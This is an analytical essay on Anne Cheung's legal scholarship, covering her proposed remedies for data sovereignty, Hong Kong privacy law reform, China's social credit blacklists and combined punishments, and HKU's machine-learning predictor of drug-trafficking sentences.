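Cheung's chapter includes independent watchdogs like the Korean commission among its five remedies. She also pointed to the Dutch data protection authority, which advised against a bill requiring telecom companies to share data during the pandemic. A watchdog can demand documents and understand technical systems in ways most individuals cannot, but Cheung acknowledged that much depends on its money, powers and independence. This is a serious limitation where the government appoints and funds the body meant to restrain it.

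The chapter also offers dynamic consent as a remedy, and Cheung now saw potential for it outside medical research. It repeats the advantages she had listed in 2017 but not her objections, which would be stronger in ordinary life. A volunteer might answer one biobank's questions with some care, but someone with 150 accounts would have to deal with requests from all of them.

Collective data rights would let people act together when each has suffered too little harm to justify suing alone. Cheung's example is an American class action against Google, which the parties settled. The lawsuit alleged that Google's contact-tracing system left sensitive information in phone logs that dozens or even hundreds of third parties could read. Such cases often depend on evidence that a public regulator has already uncovered. Hong Kong had no general procedure for class actions when Cheung wrote. Collective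 rights could also cover people whom an algorithm has grouped together, although they may not know the group exists.

The American law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must act loyally and carefully for someone who depends on their expertise. Balkin argues that online companies resemble fiduciaries because they know a great deal about their users, who cannot check what the companies do. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from using people's data to manipulate or exploit them, even if they had accepted its terms. Cheung saw enforcement as the main difficulty and suggested audits, inspections and compulsory disclosure of breaches.

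Data intermediaries would stand between individuals and the organisations that want their data. A data cooperative, for instance, could negotiate terms for all its members, explain the choices and help them withdraw. Cheung mentioned two cooperatives for medical research, MIDATA and SALUS COOP, and the EU's Data Governance Act, which was then a proposal and has applied since September 2023. An intermediary gives members more bargaining power than they have alone. But it needs income, and members have to trust that it won't favour the companies that pay for access.

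### Loyalty, sovereignty and market power

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a doctor can earn a living by serving patients well, but a company such as Facebook makes money by holding users' attention and selling targeted advertisements. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders, who benefit from that business. In Khan and Pozen's view, a duty of loyalty to users would either contradict the business model or be too weak to change it, and it could distract lawmakers from breaking up dominant companies. Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statute could require them to put users' interests first.

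Balkin's reply to Khan and Pozen addresses the conflict of legal duties but does not remove the commercial incentive. Cheung cited Khan and Pozen only on how to enforce fiduciary duties and did not answer their main objection. The objection weakens her proposal less than Balkin's because fiduciaries are only one of her five remedies, but it would still matter to any legislature that adopted that remedy first.

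The word "sovereign" causes a different problem. A sovereign state claims exclusive authority over its territory, but data about one person are often about others too. A person's genetic test reveals something about their brother, and a message is about both people who exchanged it. Cheung's evidence about people who never joined a social network shows how little exclusive control anyone could have. If each person were sovereign over all the data and inferences concerning them, their claims would constantly conflict, and the chapter gives no rule for deciding between them.

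Cheung used sovereignty as a "normative reference point", an ideal by which to judge the law, and said that it should complement existing data protection principles rather than replace them. She also stressed that people need institutions to make their claims effective, and compared some of these to guardianship. This makes her proposal more realistic, but it makes "sovereignty" a less apt name for it, since guardians usually act for people who cannot govern their own affairs. Governments also invoke sovereignty to justify their control of the internet. *Digital Sovereignty as Double-Edged Sword*, another chapter in the same book as Cheung's, describes that kind of sovereignty as both necessary and frightening.

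The Ada Lovelace Institute's working group, which included Cheung, began instead with the power of large companies. *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power* (2022) recommended making digital services open and interoperable, so that they work with competitors' services. It also called for taking control of data back from dominant companies, creating non-commercial institutions to counterbalance them and giving the public a part in technology policy. Both proposals rely on new institutions, but the report comes closer to answering Khan and Pozen, because a user who can move to a rival without losing touch with friends has some power even over a disloyal company.

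### Reform of the PDPO

Hong Kong has adopted little of this. In *Grooving Privacy Evolution with Data Ethics* (2019), the privacy commissioner's office (PCPD) said a review of the ordinance was already under way. Kennedy (2020), in *Out with the Old, In with the New*, warned that a law once considered pioneering risked falling behind because the legislature had not amended it since 2012. The government's proposals of January 2020 included compulsory notice of data breaches and a wider definition of personal data that would cover information about any identifiable person. In 2021 the legislature passed the doxing offences but neither of those two proposals.

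In *Looking back, looking forward*, a lawyer's review from January 2026, Walsh (2026) described 2025 as a year of "limited legislative reform" and did not list an amendment to the PDPO among the prospects for 2026. The commissioner has relied on guidance and inspections instead. In 2025 the office checked 60 organisations and found that 80% used AI in their daily work. Among those that used personal data in AI systems, 83% had assessed the effect on privacy beforehand. The office found no breaches of the ordinance. These assessments resemble the ones Cheung wanted, but organisations can ignore guidance more easily than a statutory duty.

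The ordinance's principles still do not include accountability, the central idea of her 2018 article. The PDPO follows guidelines that the OECD issued in 1980, and it adopted every principle in them except accountability, according to slides for a 2026 seminar by the commissioner's office (PCPD, 2026).

Even so, the old principles can protect people who have agreed to something unwise. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, scanned the faces and irises of volunteers in Hong Kong and gave them tokens in return. According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025), the commissioner found that the project had broken the rules on collection, retention, openness, access and correction, even though the volunteers had agreed to take part.

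## China's social credit system and algorithmic sentencing

China's social credit system evaluates people largely regardless of whether they consent. Cheung studied the system with Yongxi Chen, a legal scholar who was a postdoctoral fellow in HKU's law faculty when they wrote their first article on it and a research assistant professor there by their second.

In *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling* (2017), Chen and Cheung compared early local rules on social credit with three international principles: limits on collecting personal data, limits on using them, and the data subject's right to see and correct them. China then had no general data protection law. It had made the unlawful gathering and sale of personal data a crime in 2009 and extended civil protection to consumers' data in 2013, but neither law defined personal data. The local rules offered a nominal right of access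 and a few restrictions but gave people no meaningful control. The state and large companies could see a great deal about people, who did not know what counted towards their assessment or how officials interpreted it.

China has since filled part of this gap with its Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. The law defines personal information and gives people rights to see and correct it. But state bodies do not need consent when they use data to carry out their legal duties, so a person still cannot refuse to take part in social credit.

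### Three functions and a shared database

In *From Datafication to Data State* (published online in 2021 and in print in 2022), Cheung and Chen asked what China's social credit system could become. Datafication means turning people, actions and things into digital data that can be analysed and evaluated. Cheung and Chen define a data state as one that uses datafication to monitor, evaluate and control people comprehensively, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy.

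No national policy document defined "credit" or "social credit", so they sorted the system by what it did to citizens between 2014 and 2020.

| Function | What the authorities judge | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Financial credit rating | Whether someone is likely to repay a loan | Credit reports and scores from the central bank's reference centre |
| Market regulation and social governance | Whether someone obeys the law and keeps commitments | Blacklists and punishments |
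| Promotion of official values | Whether someone meets state standards of honesty and good conduct | "Redlists" of people who deserve rewards, and files on students and professionals |

The second function grew as officials broadened the meaning of "credit". In the early 2000s it meant repaying debts, and it soon included keeping contracts. Policymakers extended it in 2007 to business misconduct such as tax evasion and counterfeiting, and in 2014 to harm to public safety and the environment. Someone who neglects fire safety can now count as "trust-breaking" even if they haven't broken a promise.

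The main sanction is combined punishment. When one authority blacklists a person, many others restrict that person at the same time, even if the offence had nothing to do with them. The authorities agree on these restrictions in advance in memoranda of understanding, which are not laws. National authorities had issued over fifty memoranda by October 2020, each for a particular field such as taxation or tourism. According to an official motto, people who break trust in one matter should meet obstacles everywhere.

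A shared database, the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, makes this possible. It opened in 2015 under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. It holds blacklists, redlists, licences and administrative penalties, and every Party and state authority can use it. A citizen's social credit code is the 18-digit number on their identity card, so computers can easily match a court's records with those of a tax office. The central bank keeps financial data in a separate database, although its credit reports include unpaid court judgments.

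Social credit scores matter less than their fame abroad suggests. At least 21 cities had scoring programmes by May 2019, and their rules varied widely. Most gave modest benefits for high scores, such as faster paperwork or cheaper public services, and rarely set out punishments for low ones. Cheung and Chen suggest that officials may have avoided punishments because they remembered Suining, a county in Jiangsu province where the public resisted a 2010 scheme that penalised low scorers.

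### From an unpaid debt to a school place

Suppose a court orders a shop owner to pay a supplier, and he does not pay.

1. The court adds him to its list of "trust-breaking" people. Anyone can find his name and identity number on a public website.
2. The court sends the list to the other parties to a 2016 agreement. Its 44 signatories include government departments, Party agencies and the national railway company.
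3. He can no longer fly or take high-speed trains, and he cannot join the civil service.
4. His children may not attend expensive private schools. Courts in some cities have advised these schools to check applicants' parents against the list.

Cheung and Chen object that the label "untrustworthy" leaves out the context of a person's conduct. A school that finds the shop owner on the list cannot tell whether he hid his money or lost it. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, the main ground for listing someone is refusing to pay despite being able to, which partly answers the objection. The objection is more convincing when applied to the whole system. The ban on high-speed trains also covers people punished for smoking in a railway carriage and managers of pharmacies that broke their agreements with the social security service. These people have little in common with each other or with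 a debtor who hides his money.

Cheung and Chen also object that authorities punish people without examining the facts. The railway company accepts the court's finding without investigating the debt, and decides only whether the rules attach a punishment to the label. They call the process "semi-automated" because computers match the names but officials still apply the rules.

In the shop owner's case, a court has at least considered the supplier's claim. Tax offices and other agencies often decide without a court, and 45 of the 51 national agreements helped such agencies enforce the law. Under one of them, people who lie about being related to their spouse when they register a marriage cannot register a company for trusted status with customs, although the lie has no bearing on how the company handles its imports.

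The punishments for debtors have a clearer purpose. Chinese courts had struggled for decades to enforce their judgments, and publishing lists of defaulters made this much easier. Officials defend the school ban as a way to stop debtors spending money they owe, and the children can still go to other schools. But the ban makes children suffer for what a parent did. Cheung and Chen compare it to the "guilt by kinship" of China's political campaigns from the 1950s to the 1970s.

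### The data self

Their larger worry is that the data self, an identity that a system builds entirely from data about someone, could dominate the "bio-self", the living person. This would happen if officials relied on the record instead of looking at the person, and if people then arranged their lives to improve the record.

Market regulators were already checking credit records as a routine step in their decisions, and some authorities were extending these checks to public services and public order.

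The evidence for the second part is weaker. A city in Shandong province linked social credit to an app for ideological training. People who read the set texts and did well in quizzes could get cheaper loans from local banks, and the app had more than 210,000 users by May 2020. Cheung and Chen saw this as a probable sign that people were keen to improve their records, but some may have joined because their employer or Party branch expected it.

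People who game the system in this way cannot be sure of success, because officials can change which behaviour earns credit. Blacklisted people can apply for "credit repair" by correcting their conduct, volunteering or supporting charities. This is easier for the rich, and it is doubtful that unrelated charity work restores trust. The more effort people put into improving their records, the more they depend on the authority that keeps those records. Cheung's later idea of data self-sovereignty addresses the same danger.

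Cheung and Chen argued that China could become a data state if the three functions merged fully and the system connected with other forms of surveillance. They did not claim that it already was one. One of these other forms of surveillance is grid management, which divides neighbourhoods into small units where officials collect information, provide services and look for signs of unrest. By 2020 some cities had made this connection. But only financial rating used big data analysis, and only to a limited extent. Nine provincial-level legislatures had passed social credit regulations, but there was no national law.

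They also warned democracies against complacency, since governments there increasingly obtain data that people have given to companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 27 countries used telecom data to track people's movements. This is a weaker comparison with social credit, because tracking an epidemic does not involve judging anyone's character.

### How unified is the system?

*The Global Age of Algorithm*, an earlier essay by other scholars in the *Made in China Journal*, describes a much less coherent system, with more than 30 local governments trying out their own versions. It criticises Western media for treating social credit as a uniquely Chinese invention. An American lender, for example, had been experimenting with social media data to assess car buyers since 2013.

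The essay also warns against confusing the government's programmes with Sesame Credit, a private rating run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Chen and Cheung had discussed Sesame Credit at some length in 2017, noting that the central bank had decided not to license it and seven similar companies to rate individuals' credit. The private firms were not entirely separate from the government, because each of the eight later received an 8% stake in a licensed credit company under effective government control.

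Social credit can do harm even if the system is fragmented. *The Global Age of Algorithm* presents it as more worrying because it is part of a worldwide trend. Séverine Arsène, whom Cheung and Chen cite on fragmentation, called the system "a chimera with real claws" in the title of a 2019 paper.

Cheung and Chen accepted that the social credit system's implementation was fragmented and inconsistent, but denied that the system was merely a patchwork. State authorities set the standards everywhere, and by the end of 2020 the shared data and the punishment mechanism planned in 2014 appeared to be in place. The evidence supports them on blacklists, which worked across regions and agencies, but supports their critics on scores and moral assessment, which varied from city to city. Their article leaves out the system's evaluation of businesses, so it cannot show how much of the system concerns ordinary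 citizens.

### Law and policy since 2020

In December 2020 the central government told authorities to keep punishments proportionate and avoid harsh ones for minor faults. Cheung and Chen doubted that this would help much while combined punishments remained the core of the system. A year later, the NDRC and the central bank published a national list of permitted punishments, which gave officials less freedom to invent new ones.

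The NDRC published a draft national law for public comment in November 2022. The draft covered government, business, social conduct and the courts, and kept the broad idea that credit includes obeying the law. In March 2025 the central Party and government leadership issued a policy with 23 measures, which called for a system covering all types of people and organisations and for more data sharing through the national platform. The policy kept punishments tied to published lists and promised clearer procedures for credit repair.

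The social credit law has stalled. In January 2026, NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, still described it as "not yet enacted" on its page *Social Credit System Development Law*. In May, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) named planned laws on subjects such as childcare and social assistance, but none on social credit.

The prediction has only partly come true. The government has continued to integrate its data but has narrowed the range of punishments. Neither the draft nor the 2025 policy created a single national score for each citizen. The lack of a statute is little reassurance, because the system has run mainly on policy documents from the start.

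### Predicting sentences in drug cases

Cheung and Chen were criticising semi-automated punishment on the mainland while also helping HKU computer scientists predict prison terms in Hong Kong. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge in AI-Assisted Criminal Sentencing of Drug Trafficking Cases*, Wu, Kao and colleagues (2020) studied how to combine legal knowledge with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples.

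Drug trafficking suited the experiment because judges already calculate sentences for it partly by arithmetic. *Testing the drugs sentencing guidelines*, a comparison with England and Wales, explains that the Court of Appeal sets "drug tariffs". These use the type and weight of the drug to give a starting point, which the judge then adjusts. For example, a judge might start at 96 months and add 12 because the defendant brought the drugs across the border. An early guilty plea normally reduces the total by one third, in this case from 108 months to 72.

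The team released a public version, the HKU AI Lawyer, in May 2021. In its announcement, HKU (2021) said that legal experts supplied the guidelines, the order of the steps and the factors that judges consider. Computer scientists then used past judgments to estimate the size of each adjustment. For example, the legal experts could specify that cross-border trafficking lengthens a sentence, and the computer scientists could estimate by roughly how many months.

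The training data came from about 3,000 judgments published between 1998 and 2019, according to HKU Bulletin's *Using AI to Predict Trafficking Sentences* (2021). The predictor handles eight drugs. Users enter the type and weight of the drugs, the plea, and any aggravating or mitigating factors. They receive an estimated sentence, an explanation of how individual factors affected it, and links to similar cases.

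The team said it could predict sentences with "up to 90 per cent accuracy", according to the SCMP article *Hong Kong drug offenders get clearer view of options*. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate, and "up to" suggests some results were worse. The public used the tool about 50 times a day in late 2021.

Wu and colleagues also applied their predictors to fairness, explaining predictions, identifying the facts that matter most and detecting changes in legal rules. Fairness is difficult because a model trained on past sentences will tend to repeat any bias in them. Rule changes have since become a practical problem. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal revised the guidelines for heroin, cocaine and ice (crystal methamphetamine), giving judges more flexibility over large quantities (Kwong, 2025, *Drug sentencing guidelines revised*).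 A model cannot learn this change from judgments made before 2020. The team's design should make the model easier to update, since lawyers can enter new starting points without waiting for thousands of new cases.

Six of the paper's eight authors, including Cheung, joined Felix Chan to test the value of legal knowledge more directly in a system for searching and summarising judgments. Wu, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Search and Summarization of Judgments Using Topic Modeling*, used 832 Hong Kong personal injury judgments. Their software looked for groups of words that tend to appear together, then highlighted the 5% of paragraphs most relevant to a user's query. They compared three versions:

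- The first used the full text without legal guidance.
- The second used only passages that law students had marked as important.
- The third also sorted those passages into four aspects of a case: the plaintiff's background, injury, treatment and loss.

Eight legal experts graded the paragraphs for 20 real queries without knowing which version had chosen them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three versions scored 0.66, 0.64 and 0.86. The third produced 18 good summaries, while each of the others produced nine. The improvement therefore came from organising important passages as a lawyer would, not just from marking them. The test was small. The experts also graded only paragraphs that at least one version had selected, so a high score does not show that the software found everything important in a judgment.

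Both papers predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their results are a poor guide to what software can do now. The problem they addressed remains. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) cites the trafficking paper, and *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) still faults machine learning models for not fully following the logic of sentencing guidelines.

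The predictor also reduces a defendant to a few facts, much as a blacklist does, but it imposes nothing on the defendant. Cheung intended it for lawyers, social workers and teachers who have to explain the law, and the Hong Kong Federation of Youth Groups used it in work with young people at risk of drug crime. A wrong estimate could still mislead someone deciding whether to plead guilty, so it does not replace a lawyer's advice.

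Sentencing remains the judge's task. The Hong Kong Judiciary's July 2024 guidelines allow judges and court staff to use generative AI, which produces text and other content, for work such as summaries, translation and routine correspondence. They must check the results and may not delegate judicial functions to the AI. The guidelines also advise against using it for legal analysis unless it has proved reliable and can protect confidential information. The HKU predictor is not generative AI, so the guidelines do not directly address it, but a judge who simply adopted its estimate would also be delegating a judicial function, in this case sentencing.
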